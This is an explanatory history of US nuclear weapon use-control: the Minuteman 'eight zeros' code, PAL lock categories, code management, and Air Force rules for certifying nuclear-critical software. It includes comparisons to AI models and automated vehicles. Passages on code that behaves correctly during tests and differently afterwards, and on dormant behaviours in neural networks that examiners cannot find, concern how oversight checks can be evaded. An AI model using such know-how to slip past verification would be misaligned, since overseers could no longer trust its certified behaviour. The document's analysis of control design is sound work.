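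The scope of this denial depends on the word "used". If it refers to wartime launches, the denial would be true of any code, because nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war. If it refers to the procedure that crews trained to follow, the denial directly contradicts Blair. The closing phrase, "as claimed by Dr. Bruce Blair", suggests that the Air Force meant to contradict him. Under either reading, the denial doesn't establish what digits the panel showed. Blair adds that the rest of the document described crews of the 1970s as needing a code from outside but didn't mention that this requirement began in 1977.

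He answered in 2015 with the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual in force in June 1973, the code switches were set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist includes a step for a crew member to move the enable switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds a step for the crew to insert an unlock code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the command needed to remove the enable code from the launch center to eliminate the center's "independent launch capability". The code would then arrive only in the message authorizing a launch.

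Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. The phrase "under normal conditions" in 1973 does not establish that the zeros were a working code, because the 1978 manual uses the same phrase for a peacetime setting that was plainly not the unlock code. The 1973 checklist is better evidence, because a crew that only moved a switch would have sent whatever the panel already held. The SAC history is the strongest evidence, because SAC could not have removed a code from the launch center unless one was there. The public knows all three mainly through Blair's quotations, but he gives page references. The National Park Service history also agrees with his sequence, describing a panel that required an unlock code as a modification made "in later years" to the original launch steps.

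It is therefore almost settled that before 1977 a Minuteman crew needed no secret code from outside to enable its missiles. The claim that the code was eight zeros is well supported for the early 1970s by Blair's own service and the 1973 manual. It is less well supported for the whole period from 1962 that press accounts give. According to the University of Arkansas Press description, the original enable panel had ten switches, one for each missile, and the Air Force repurposed it in the modification of about 1968. The panel with digits was apparently added later.

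Blair's claim about motive is harder to confirm. He wrote that SAC chose the zeros to circumvent the safeguard because it worried more about delays to a wartime order than about an unauthorized launch. This fits the services' earlier objections to locks, but none of the documents he quotes gives SAC's reason. McNamara's outrage is also weak evidence, because he was recalling events from four decades earlier. Using zeros did not breach Kennedy's 1962 order, NSAM 160, because it covered only weapons for NATO commands.

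*The secret code is 00000000*, a June 2004 message to a cryptography mailing list, gives a more sympathetic reading of SAC. It argues that the locks were meant to protect weapons against physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers, so an open code in a guarded silo was unsurprising. This describes the original worry about bases in Europe fairly well. But Kennedy's science adviser had listed unauthorized use by American forces among the dangers a lock could address, and Fletcher's group wanted Minuteman missiles disabled until an enable order arrived. A code that every crew knew also would not have helped much if captors took a launch center with its crew and checklists.

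Blair has also given two accounts of why SAC changed the system. In 2004 he described a 1977 article, written with Garry Brewer, that urged the Air Force to activate the locks to guard against terrorists, and added that they were activated that same year. The SAC history he quoted in 2015 attributes the change to Rivet Save, a program to reduce the number of crews. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* puts the reduction at a third and describes 24-hour alert tours during which one officer could sleep. SAC needed equipment to compensate for the sleeping officer, so it removed the enable code from the launch center.

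### A lock that passes inspection

An inspector who visited a launch center in 1973 would have found the enable panel in place, the switches set as the manual required, and the crew following its checklist. Every item would have passed, because the Air Force manual prescribed the setting that left the missiles open to the crew. To find the problem, the inspector would have had to ask who knew the code, or request a demonstration that the missiles stayed disabled when the crew had received nothing from outside. A senior official who asked only whether the locks were installed would have received a true but misleading answer.

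An organization that resents a control can therefore keep the hardware and paperwork but make the control ineffective, even while acting in good faith. SAC's duty was to launch when ordered, and a missing code would have prevented that, while SAC believed that keys, votes and screening already guarded against an unauthorized launch. The codes became an effective control when they gave SAC something it wanted, a smaller crew force. A unit that fears false mismatches will halt its automated vehicles has a similar motive to put every available model version on the approved list, and the daily check would then always report a match.

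An open lock does not always indicate this failure, because another control may be working. According to Blair, bombs in storage on SAC's bases had active PALs to protect them against theft. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they opened these locks and relied instead on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. The crew still needed a code, but an inspector who looked only at the bomb would have reported a failure.

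### Submarines without coded locks

The Navy's ballistic missile submarines had no coded control devices until the second half of the 1990s. The captain and the executive officer had to agree that an order was valid, and a launch also required several other crew members, who held keys in separate safes. This made it very difficult for one person to launch a missile alone, but a crew acting together had everything it needed on board. In 1961, Fletcher's group suspected that Polaris, the first of these submarine missiles, had safety problems similar to Minuteman's, and recommended a similar examination.

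The usual argument for the exception is that a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio and may be the last force left after a surprise attack, so a code that fails to arrive could disable the weapons meant to survive. A submarine on patrol is also much harder to seize than a bunker in Europe, and a launch takes more people than the two in a Minuteman capsule. But the extra people help less if they are not independent. A submarine's crew lives together for weeks under one captain, whose orders they have trained to obey, and they may have no outside source to check what he tells them.

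The end of the Cold War weakened the argument from urgency. A government fail-safe review recommended coded control devices for the submarines, and the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) announced that all nuclear weapon systems should have such devices by 1997. Defense Secretary William Perry attributed the changes to the new political situation and the reduced role of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026), a nuclear-risk nonprofit, finds compelling evidence that the Defense Department carried out the recommendation, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The submarine gap lasted about twenty years longer than the Minuteman gap, but officials had acknowledged it as an exception, so they could debate and then close it.

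Blair recounts that a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over a main radio station that transmitted launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy rewrote its procedures so that crews would consider an order's context as well as its code, and would not immediately carry out an order that came unexpectedly, even if it looked valid. The Air Force did not give its Minuteman crews the same rule, because their missiles might have been destroyed if they delayed during a surprise attack.

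## 1970s to 2004: Later locks and the management of their codes

While Minuteman crews could enable their own missiles and submarines had no coded locks, engineers kept improving the locks on American weapons in Europe, but the improvements reached the bases slowly. During an armed conflict between two NATO members in 1974, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Fitting PALs to the rest took two more years. In 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had only a mechanical combination lock, the type the AEC had offered in 1962 as a stopgap.

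### The PAL categories

The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) is a declassified list of the locks in service and the weapons that carried them. The catalogue date must be too early, because the text attributes the locks to the Department of Energy, which was not created until 1977. The list covers mechanical locks and categories A, B and D. What the public knows about categories C and F, and most of what it knows about wrong code entries and disablement, comes from unofficial accounts that sometimes disagree.

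| Lock | Code | Limit on wrong entries | Several types of code | Disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Five digits on the declassified list; three or four in other accounts | None reported | No | None reported |
| Category A | One code of four digits | None reported | No | None reported |
| Category B | One code of four digits | On later models | No | None reported |
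| Category C | Six digits | Yes | None reported | Accounts differ on whether wrong entries disable the weapon or only lock it |
| Category D | Six unlock codes of six digits each | Yes | Yes, including training and disabling codes | By code; in some accounts also after too many wrong entries |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Yes | Yes | By code, and automatically after repeated wrong entries |

Some references omit Category C, which may have been a late model of Category B. Artillery shells, demolition charges and the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles had mechanical locks. Donald Wilkes had originally invented his coded switch for demolition charges, but it spread to bombs and missiles while the charges still had tumbler locks.

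Category A was for the Pershing missile, whose crew entered the code with a portable device. Category B needed fewer wires, so a controller in an aircraft's cockpit could operate it. A bomb could then stay locked while the aircraft stood on alert, and the crew could unlock it in flight once the code arrived. The controller could also check the code, relock the bomb or change its code. The B-1 bomber lacked the equipment for this, apparently to save money, so ground crews had to unlock its bombs before takeoff, leaving a separate coded switch to prevent their release.

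Limiting wrong entries made short codes workable. Six digits give a million combinations, so a thief who gets only a few attempts has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But a flustered crew that enters the code wrongly could also lock itself out of a weapon it has orders to use.

Engineers designed the Category D switch for Lance, a battlefield missile, and gave it six unlock codes, any of which would allow arming. This let headquarters unlock some weapons and leave others locked. For example, all the weapons in a region might share one code, all the Lance warheads a second, and each battalion's warheads a third. Headquarters could then release one battalion's warheads by sending only that battalion's code. With a single shared code, sending the code for one limited strike would have unlocked every weapon in the region. A training code let a crew rehearse the whole procedure and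 get a realistic response while the weapon stayed locked.

Disablement addressed the hardest of Jerome Wiesner's four objectives, protection against captors. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began work on a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it could work. A disabled weapon had to go back to the factory for reassembly. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed unable to detonate such a weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot test that belief, and the official definition of use control is more cautious because it includes measures that only delay unauthorized use.

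### Unique signals

Safety engineers developed the unique signal to address a hazard that locks do not, in which a crash or fire damages a cable and stray current reaches the arming circuits. The signal is a pattern that a fault or accident is very unlikely to produce. Its purpose, according to *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, a 1992 Sandia report, is to communicate the intent to detonate unambiguously, even in "ill-defined abnormal environments". It is a fixed sequence of two kinds of pulse, 24 pulses long in some devices and 47 in others, and a safety switch in the weapon closes only if the whole sequence arrives in the right order. A random sequence of 24 pulses would match about once in 17 million attempts. Because real faults often produce steady or repeating currents, designers choose sequences without symmetry or repetition. They also avoid storing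 the sequence in any component between the signal's source and the switch, where a short circuit could release it. All switches of one model respond to the same sequence, which is usually unclassified because secrecy does not protect against a short circuit. A PAL code, by contrast, is short and changeable and must be kept secret. Software engineers make the same distinction when they use checksums to detect damaged files and digital signatures to detect forged ones.

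### Making, splitting and changing codes

Code management means making, distributing, storing, changing and destroying use-control codes. The detailed rules are classified, but the outline is public. Communications-security specialists in the Defense Department devised the scheme for managing PAL codes. Under the 2024 Department of Defense instruction, the National Security Agency sets minimum standards for protecting cryptographic material, and an assistant secretary oversees the protection of the coding equipment. The units that hold the weapons therefore handle the codes under rules written by others.

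Unlock codes are easy to confuse with authorization codes. An unlock code opens a PAL, while an authorization code, like the one in a sealed authenticator, is evidence that an order is genuine. Unlock codes are held fairly widely, although not by the commanders of individual weapons, and authorization codes are held much more closely. The codes the president carries identify him and do not open any weapon. Jimmy Carter reportedly left his in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, and the FBI took Ronald Reagan's with his clothing after he was shot in 1981. Someone who found either president's codes might have tried to impersonate him, but no weapon would have needed recoding.

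When a code is split between two people, neither can open the lock alone. Some mechanical locks used five numbers. One person knew the first two, the other knew the last two, and both knew the middle one. Splitting the code is stronger than ordinary two-person control, which fails if the second person is asleep or looking away. But if one person is killed, the survivor cannot open the lock, so somebody must keep a spare copy of each half, and every copy needs protection.

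Units recode weapons periodically. They also need to do so after a suspected compromise or when people who know the codes leave, since those people may still remember them. In outline, an authorized office generates a new code and sends it to both the weapons site and the headquarters that may have to release the code. A two-person team enters it and confirms that the weapon has accepted it. Staff then update the records and destroy the old code.

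Poor records can defeat this procedure even if the codes stay secret. If a team has recoded sixty of a hundred weapons when war breaks out, headquarters needs to know which sixty. An authentic order sent with the old code would leave those weapons locked. Similarly, when a fleet is halfway through changing model versions, a vehicle may fail a check only because nobody has updated the list.

Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official for atomic energy, wrote in 1987 that distributing the codes too widely could compromise control, while holding them at too few locations could leave the force unable to act after an enemy attack. If only one headquarters held the codes, destroying it would disable every weapon that depended on them. Each additional headquarters reduces that risk but could also leak the codes or release them without authority.

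Choosing how many codes to use involves a similar trade-off. One code for 600 weapons is quick to send, but a leak exposes all 600. If each weapon has its own six-digit code, a leak exposes only one, but headquarters must send 3,600 digits without error over links that may be slow or damaged. Dividing the weapons into 20 groups cuts the message to 120 digits, and a leak exposes only 30 weapons. Category D locks made such groupings practical because each weapon could belong to several groups at once.

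Codes also protect less once a war has begun. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards focus on the period before the president authorizes nuclear use, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike. The locks can reduce this danger only if headquarters has released codes for just a few weapons, or can relock or recode the others. Cotter wrote that the management scheme allowed for recalling control during and after a crisis. But recall requires someone to reach the weapons, which is harder in combat than in peacetime storage.

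### The Code Management System

The armed forces had accumulated the equipment for these tasks over thirty to forty years, for different weapons and users, and by the mid-1990s it was becoming difficult to maintain. Sandia began work on a replacement in 1995 and settled on a development strategy in 1997, according to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*. The new Code Management System first became fully operational on 30 November 2001, for the weapons in Europe.

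The system lets people with custody of weapons plan, store, change and track codes. They can also interrogate a weapon, that is, query its lock electronically. Most code procedures test an order or a permission, but interrogation gives evidence about the equipment, though only about the lock.

Sandia Lab News reported that the system consisted of fourteen products, nine software and five hardware. Sandia (2002), in a review of the year's accomplishments, counts seventeen. The system's central device is a cryptographic processor that looks like a large metal laptop and works with any current cryptographic system for nuclear command and control. Sandia delivered the processor to Europe in 1997, before the other products, partly because of concerns about how older equipment would handle the year 2000. The field equipment fits into a kit the size of a small suitcase, and the first delivery included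 enough products for fifty kits.

The main gain in security came from encryption. Together with a retrofit of the B61 bomb, the system allowed units to recode weapons without exposing the codes at any point. A technician can therefore change a code without learning it, so units no longer have to change it again when the technician transfers. Encryption does not stop the technician from damaging the weapon or entering a false record, so two-person control is still necessary.

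With the new system, units no longer needed different machines, spare parts and training for different weapons, and engineers could upgrade it one module at a time. But a flaw in shared equipment can affect every unit that uses it, whereas a flaw in one of the old machines affected only some of the weapons. The system also contained about 160,000 lines of software, not counting comments, and all of it needed checking.

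Sandia planned to replace the remaining code equipment for all American military users by the end of 2003 or early 2004. According to later accounts, all PAL systems had the new equipment by spring 2004. These accounts fit the plan, but they are weaker evidence than the report of the delivery in Europe, which Sandia published after the delivery had taken place.

### Separating knowledge of weaknesses from access

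Encrypted recoding keeps codes from the people who work on the weapons. The 2024 instruction also bars people with Sigma 14 access, who may know the weapons' weaknesses, from two-person teams. The ban does not necessarily cover everyone who knows how the locks work, because it does not mention Sigma 15, the separate category that mainly covers the design and function of use-control systems. The Department of Defense requires an assistant secretary to notify the military departments when defense personnel receive access to either category, but it requires the departments to track only people with Sigma 14 access.

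The instruction does not explain the ban, but the ban probably reflects a limit of two-person control. Someone who has studied a weapon's vulnerabilities might do something that an ordinary partner would mistake for routine maintenance. Extending the ban to Sigma 15 would presumably exclude some people who need to understand the locks to maintain them.

The U.S. Air Force has a similar rule for its unauthorized launch studies, which examine how somebody might launch a missile without authority. The rule limits the later assignments of anyone who had access to the studies or their data, including civilians and reservists. The restriction has to apply to the person because changing a code makes the old one useless but does not remove a known weakness, which remains until engineers correct it.

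The same rule would suit automated vehicles. The people who search for ways to get an unapproved model past a version check should not also install the models. In a small technical unit, the same three or four specialists may do both jobs, and separating the jobs would then mean hiring more staff.

### Possession without control

Codes can also divide control of a weapon between two countries. Before the locks were introduced, American control at a German airfield that Harold Agnew visited in 1960 depended on an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off in the loaded aircraft without authority. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acting on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander there to destroy the missiles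 rather than allow a launch without the president's permission.

An allied pilot may have the aircraft, the bomb and an order from his own government, but if the bomb has a PAL, he also needs a code from the American chain of command. Either country can therefore prevent a strike, Washington by withholding the code and the ally by keeping its pilots on the ground.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia alone controlled the codes and the command system needed to use it. Some accounts describe electronic locks like American PALs, but according to an American memoir, the Soviet Union had no such locks and relied on people watching other people. Ukraine lacked operational control in either case. In 1994 it agreed to have the weapons destroyed and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without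 nuclear weapons.

The Ukrainian case is good evidence that withholding codes can deny a country immediate use of weapons on its own soil, but weaker evidence that the codes would have kept Ukraine out indefinitely. A lock that delays a thief until guards arrive is less effective against a government that holds the weapons for years when no guards are coming to recover them. Ukraine gave up the arsenal, so nobody found out how long the codes would have worked.

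The United States has also discussed use control with other nuclear powers, reasoning that everyone is safer if no country's weapons can be used without authorization. In the early 1970s it helped France through "negative guidance," in which French scientists described their own designs and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. The United States used this method to stay within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and as a result France built its own locks. The Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help in the 1990s because it thought helping would reveal too much about American weapon design.

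Many American specialists considered Pakistan's arsenal the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists and favored sharing PAL technology. Government lawyers concluded that the United States could not legally share it, and Pakistani officials worried that the equipment would contain a hidden switch that Washington could use to turn off their weapons. No public evidence indicates that the United States planned such a switch, but Pakistan could not have ruled one out without examining the design in detail, and the United States had reasons to keep that design secret. A military that runs a supplier's AI model has a similar reason to ask whether the supplier can disable it.

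From 2001, the United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision and nuclear-detection equipment, and training for the Pakistani personnel who guard the weapons. The aid improved physical security without giving Washington any control over the weapons' use. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own coded locks. That removed the risk of an American kill switch, but American officials had to judge from outside how well the locks work.

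## 1970s to 2024: Certifying the software in nuclear weapon systems

As missiles, bombers and code equipment gradually came to depend on software, a programming error or hidden instruction could produce an arming or launch signal that nobody had ordered. Independent cross-checking of missile software dates from the 1970s, but the surviving public rules are later. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), which replaced a regulation of May 1990, contained criteria for certifying software as well as hardware. Another Air Force standard, MIL-STD-1822A, covered nuclear critical software, meaning software that can affect the signals that authorize, arm, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. This software could be evaluated through either a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) or independent verification and validation, an ordinary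 engineering practice in which a separate organization checks that a program meets its requirements.

Ordinary testing suits this software badly because its most important requirements concern what it must never do. Analytic Design Laboratories, a contractor that proposed software tools for NSCCA, gave the example of a missile that must not launch without the proper authorization codes. One successful trial can show that the launch software accepts the right codes, but showing that it never proceeds without them would require trying every other input. If the software accepts a 64-bit message, a computer that runs a million trials a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Examiners therefore have to read the program and work out what it can do. This is feasible only if the program is small, stable and readable, and many of the Air Force's rules help keep it that way.

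The current rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual usually cited as DAFMAN 91-119 and last changed in August 2022. The manual is good evidence of what the Air Force requires, but a rulebook is weak evidence of what happens in practice. Program offices, which buy and maintain the weapon systems, can request a deviation from any requirement they cannot meet.

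### What counts as software

The Air Force's definition of software covers the instructions a processor runs, as well as scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. It also covers logic built permanently into a chip, because engineers design such chips with similar tools and the chips face similar threats. A program office therefore cannot avoid certification by moving a decision out of the code and into a settings file. Under this definition, a file of model weights would presumably count as software too.

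The rules apply to test equipment as well as the weapon system, because faulty equipment could damage a critical component or pass one that is already damaged. Some software in storage and maintenance buildings is exempt, for example if it has been on the market for at least five years and is used as its designers intended.

Aircraft mission planning software is also exempt. The Air Force reasons that a crew member establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. But if the planning software calculates the wrong coordinates and the crew member enters them as given, a human has approved the target but may have had no way to notice the error.

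### Tracing critical signals

A critical signal is an action or message that helps to ready a nuclear weapon for use or to make it safe again. Critical signals include entering a PAL code, the crew's consent to pre-arming, launching a missile, releasing a bomb, arming, and validating the target location before the fuze can work. The safing command, which returns a weapon to a safe state, is also a critical signal because software that blocks it is as dangerous as software that arms a weapon by mistake.

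Every critical signal has to start with human intent, meaning a deliberate act by an authorized person. The program office traces each signal from that act to the weapon function it activates. For every component on the route, the analysis has to cover what the component could do to the signal and what protects the signal there.

A component's software can be nuclear critical if the component can interpret the signal, or alter it without the receiver detecting the change. For example, a converter that passes on an encrypted pre-arming message in a different digital format cannot read the message or meaningfully change it, so its software is not nuclear critical. If the message were unprotected, the converter's software could become nuclear critical and need a far stricter check. Designers can therefore reduce the amount of critical code by protecting the signals, and the Air Force expects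 them to design the system so that few updates change that code.

The rules make a weapon harder to ready than to make safe. The final launch or release signal requires two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident, but one action must be enough to withdraw consent at any time before launch or release. Safing commands take priority over all other messages. The software may not store the unique signal for pre-arming in a directly usable form, and it may assemble the signal only after an operator acts. Developers must represent commands in memory with patterns so different that two flipped bits cannot produce a valid command. This protects against memory faults much as a unique signal protects against stray current in a cable.

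### The three levels of check

The Air Force Safety Center, which grants the safety certification, decides how strict a check each piece of software needs. The strictest is the NSCCA. Below it is the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), which is also independent but rests on the assumption that any faults are accidental. Regression testing, the lightest check, repeats existing tests after a change to make sure nothing else has broken.

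| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical software | Starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that can affect one | Carries targeting data, supplies navigation data, or tests critical components | Has changed, does not normally affect critical signals, but connects to software that does |
| Who does the check | An independent organization | An independent organization | The developer or another organization the program office names |
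| What the check looks for | Correct behavior, unintended actions and sabotage | Correct behavior | Harm to critical signals from the change |
| Source of the tests | The verifier writes its own | The verifier may reuse the developer's | The developer's tests |

The level of analysis a program needs can depend on where it runs as well as what it does. A harmless program needs an NSCCA if it shares an unprotected area of memory with nuclear critical software, because a fault in one could overwrite the other. Combining data can also raise the level. Two independent navigation sources, such as radar and an inertial system, may not need even an NSATE, since neither alone determines the weapon's position. The program that merges their readings into one position would most likely need an NSCCA.

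The level is also higher when no people are involved. Software needs an NSATE if it helps secure a weapon system alongside human guards or operators, and an NSCCA if it is solely responsible for security. The rule is based on the assumption that a person would notice at least some of the software's failures.

For the two independent checks, the verifier breaks broad safety objectives down into detailed requirements and derives its tests from those requirements. It must be able to trace each test back to an objective. An NSCCA has to establish that the system performs its authorized functions when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". No finite set of tests can establish this completely, so verifiers combine testing with analysis of the code. The Air Force judges that tests are more likely than document reviews to expose odd behavior in a complex system.

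### Independence and secret tests

The verifier must be independent of the developer in management, funding and technical work. The two must not belong to the same company. If both are government organizations, their chains of command must not meet below the head of a major command or the director of an agency.

People who leave the verifier must wait three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer, before they join the developer's team on the same program. In the meantime they may work elsewhere in the developer's company. The wait keeps the programmers from learning the verifier's methods, and presumably also makes the verifier's staff less tempted to go easy on a future employer. The manual has no matching restriction on moves from the developer to the verifier, although people who helped write a program may be slow to see its faults.

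An NSCCA team must write its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions before it sees any such tests from the developer. It may not share its methods, plans or other test data with the developer, and everyone on the team signs a nondisclosure agreement. Even a fault report must leave out details that would let the developer infer which test found the fault. Without this secrecy, a saboteur on the developer's staff could write code that behaves correctly during the tests and differently afterwards. However, the secrecy also gives an honest programmer less help in reproducing a fault, so the programmer may correct only the symptom.

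The verifier's independence is somewhat weakened because the program office, which has a schedule to meet, chooses the verifier. But the Safety Center must approve the choice, and it receives the verifier's final report directly. It also receives direct reports of any fault that looks like deliberate sabotage, so the program office cannot hide such a fault from the certifying authority.

### Rebuilding the program

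Programmers write human-readable source code, which a compiler translates into the machine instructions that a weapon system runs. An examiner who reads only the source code cannot be sure that the delivered program came from it. At the end of an NSCCA or NSATE, the verifier therefore compiles the program again and compares the result with the developer's file bit for bit. If necessary, the verifier can also convert the machine instructions back into a more readable form to compare their contents.

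A match shows that the delivered program came from the source code the verifier studied. It doesn't show that the source code is safe, which the rest of the analysis has to establish, or that nobody tampered with the compiler. The verifier gets its own copy of the compiler from the original supplier, so tampering with the developer's copy would probably cause a mismatch. But both organizations should use the same tools, so if the supplier had shipped the same corrupted compiler to everyone, both would produce the same corrupted program and the files would match.

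The Air Force does not certify compilers. Developers have to use mature ones from reputable suppliers and acquire them in ways that prevent tampering, such as "blind buys", in which the supplier cannot tell that the customer builds nuclear weapon systems. A blind buy protects against a supplier who wants to target nuclear weapons, but offers less protection against a flaw that the supplier sends to all customers.

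The compiler and the processor influence what a program does, so changing either reopens certification. Software that would normally need an NSCCA needs another when engineers move it to a different processor or rebuild it with changed tools, even if the source code is unchanged. The verifier then concentrates on the effects of the move. If an update to something else requires engineers to rebuild nuclear critical software from unchanged source code, the developer runs regression tests and must provide evidence that the critical part is identical to the certified version.

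The same principle limits how far the Air Force relies on other agencies. The Department of Energy lists "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility" for surety among the objectives of its August 2026 order, but the two departments do not both examine every program. The Air Force accepts Energy Department software without recertifying it if the software runs in that department's own equipment and its operating and development environments are identical to those in which the department qualified it. The processor design, clock rate, operating system and compiler must all match. Air Force software must still validate every message from such equipment down to the bit.

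### Transport and loading

An approved program can change on its way to the weapon system, so the U.S. Air Force requires encryption, digital signatures or similar protection when nuclear software travels by radio or over a link outside the weapon system's immediate control. The exception is software that the weapon system stores where nothing can corrupt it and verifies at every restart. Software on a rewritable drive needs protection that reveals tampering.

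Developers can also use write-once discs. They must record everything in a single session on a fresh disc and then finalize it so that nobody can add anything later. They then compare the whole disc with the original bit for bit, using different software from the program that wrote the disc, because a defective program might report that its own bad copy was good.

The last check takes place in the weapon system. The software may run only after the system has loaded and verified all program instructions and initialization files. The system must treat loading as failed until it receives a positive result, and the crew must be told the result. Secure boot, a chain of cryptographic checks that begins in trusted hardware, keeps unapproved programs from starting.

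If software detects an unauthorized change to its code while running, it must also return to a known safe state and stop all critical signals. This requirement settles the always/never conflict in favor of "never", at least for the software. According to the manual, none of its requirements will reduce a weapon system's reliability. That is hard to accept in full, because a false alarm from an integrity check would stop an authorized launch as effectively as a real alarm.

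### The Master Nuclear Certification List

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last changed in March 2026, makes software approval one part of a larger process for all equipment. Design certification covers an item's safety, its compatibility with the weapon, the rules for operating the weapon system and the technical manuals. Operational certification covers the people and the unit that will use the item. Certification of a new weapon system is complete when the first unit qualifies, but each later unit has to pass its own initial inspection.

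When everything is complete, the commander of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center signs a summary letter and the item goes on the Master Nuclear Certification List, the official list of every certified item except procedures. Units may use only listed items in nuclear operations, and they must review changes to the list at least once a month to see how they affect operations. Allied forces must meet the same criteria before the Air Force may permit them to use American nuclear weapons.

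Each year, units survey all their certified support equipment, such as test sets and loading vehicles. They confirm that each identification plate is readable and matches the list. The survey does not cover aircraft or missile components, or equipment in depots or with deployed forces. A unit that gets equipment back from deployment should check it for unauthorized modifications before using it in nuclear operations.

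A test set could have the correct plate and the wrong program, just as a vehicle could transmit "version 7" while running different software. The U.S. Air Force partly addresses this problem by controlling changes. Under a companion Air Force manual on hardware, some general-purpose equipment counts as certified only while it is in its original condition, and any modification that could affect its software needs the Safety Center's approval.

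### Code that examiners cannot certify

Some of the coding rules would exclude AI models as engineers usually build and run them.

Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another program. Otherwise, the program in service might come to differ from the approved one, and the bit-for-bit comparison would show only that they matched on the day of delivery. Processors can enforce part of this rule by making the memory that holds instructions read-only and by refusing to run anything in the memory that holds variables. An AI model with fixed weights would satisfy the rule. A model that keeps learning in the field changes its weights, which are data rather than instructions, so the literal wording might not cover it. But the purpose of the rule clearly does, and the Air Force counts data files as software.

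The Air Force also rejects just-in-time compilation, which translates a program into machine instructions while it is running. The instructions can differ between runs, so examiners have no fixed file to compare. For the same reason, a program must use the same memory layout every time it runs, and developers should write new programs in Ada, C or C++. AI inference software often compiles parts of itself for the particular chip at run time, so it could violate the ban on just-in-time compilation even if its weights never changed. Software that has to cancel a critical signal or make a weapon safe must not use any algorithm with random execution, which would exclude a model that selects its output by random sampling.

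The hardest requirement for AI to meet is that the verifier must be able to read and audit all source code easily, including generated code. Documentation can support the evaluation but cannot be its only basis. Open-source and commercial programs qualify only if their source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. The source code of an AI model's inference program could meet this standard. But the model's behavior comes largely from its weights, and giving the verifier all of them would not solve the problem, because nobody can determine what a model will do in every situation by reading billions of numbers.

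Developers must also remove unused code, which gives examiners less to read and a saboteur fewer places to hide malicious code. The Air Force prefers to check for unused code by running the program and recording whether every statement executes. Nobody has an equivalent way to find and remove every dormant behavior in a neural network.

The Air Force accepts a track record in place of a full source review for one type of program, the real-time operating system, which schedules tasks so that they meet strict deadlines. Such a system can qualify if it has been commercially available for at least five years, its supplier still supports it, and the supplier has updated the core of its scheduler less than twice a year on average. The exception is reasonable for a product with many customers and a stable design, because other users have probably found many of the faults. It would be of little help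 for AI models, since developers usually replace them long before five years have passed.

### Continuous delivery

Many software companies release small changes every day through continuous delivery, a method in which automated tests clear each change for use. The Air Force added rules on this method to its software manual in August 2022. Program offices are not allowed to use the method to deliver software that needs an NSCCA or NSATE.

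The main objection to continuous delivery is that it treats tests by the developer and the program office as sufficient, so using it to release nuclear critical software would bypass the independent verifier. The Air Force points out that regulators of civil aviation and nuclear power plants also require independent checks. It also argues that nobody can certify nuclear critical software one component at a time, because two components that are safe separately may be unsafe when they share a processor or memory. Each release for operational use therefore has to be complete. A developer can still work in small steps internally, as long as no intermediate version reaches the field.

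Other software in the same weapon system can change as often as the program office likes if the design isolates it from the nuclear critical software. The two must run on separate processors or in memory areas that the operating system strictly separates. The nuclear critical software must not process any input from the other software. It can send status data, but only over a one-way physical link. It must send the data automatically, because answering a request would mean processing an input. The other software also must not be able to decrypt critical signals.

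The independent verifier reviews this design and the release process but does not have to examine each later release. Regression tests of the interfaces and shared hardware must run automatically for every release. If the tests take too long, the program office is supposed to add resources instead of cutting tests to meet a deadline. The Safety Center can still order an NSCCA or NSATE of unchanged nuclear critical software when many changes have accumulated around it.

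This arrangement makes fast updates safe by preventing the updated program from influencing the weapon. It does not work for a program meant to give the critical software information or advice, so each improvement to such a program would require a new certification.

### The same update in two programs

Suppose engineers want a program to wait 200 milliseconds for the next sensor reading, instead of 100, before it reports a fault. They need to change only one number in a configuration file.

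In the first case, the developer changes a number in a program that shows maintenance crews the temperature of a cooling system. The program runs on its own processor and receives data through a one-way link. The verifier and the Safety Center have already approved this design and the release process. The developer runs the automated tests, including regression tests of the interfaces. If the program passes, the new version can go into use without a new certification, perhaps on the same day. A mistake might delay a maintenance warning by a tenth of a second.

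The engineers then make the same change in arming software, where the reading comes from the switch with which a crew member gives or withdraws consent. The update now takes a much longer route:

1. The program office describes the change in a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which includes an analysis of the critical signals that the change could affect.
2. The Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the organizations responsible for each part of certification, and they identify what they require. The program manager writes a detailed plan for their signature.
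3. The Safety Center approves the verifier's plan for an NSCCA.
4. The verifier examines the changed software and every component that interfaces with it. It looks for errors and sabotage, and runs the software on hardware equivalent to the production model.
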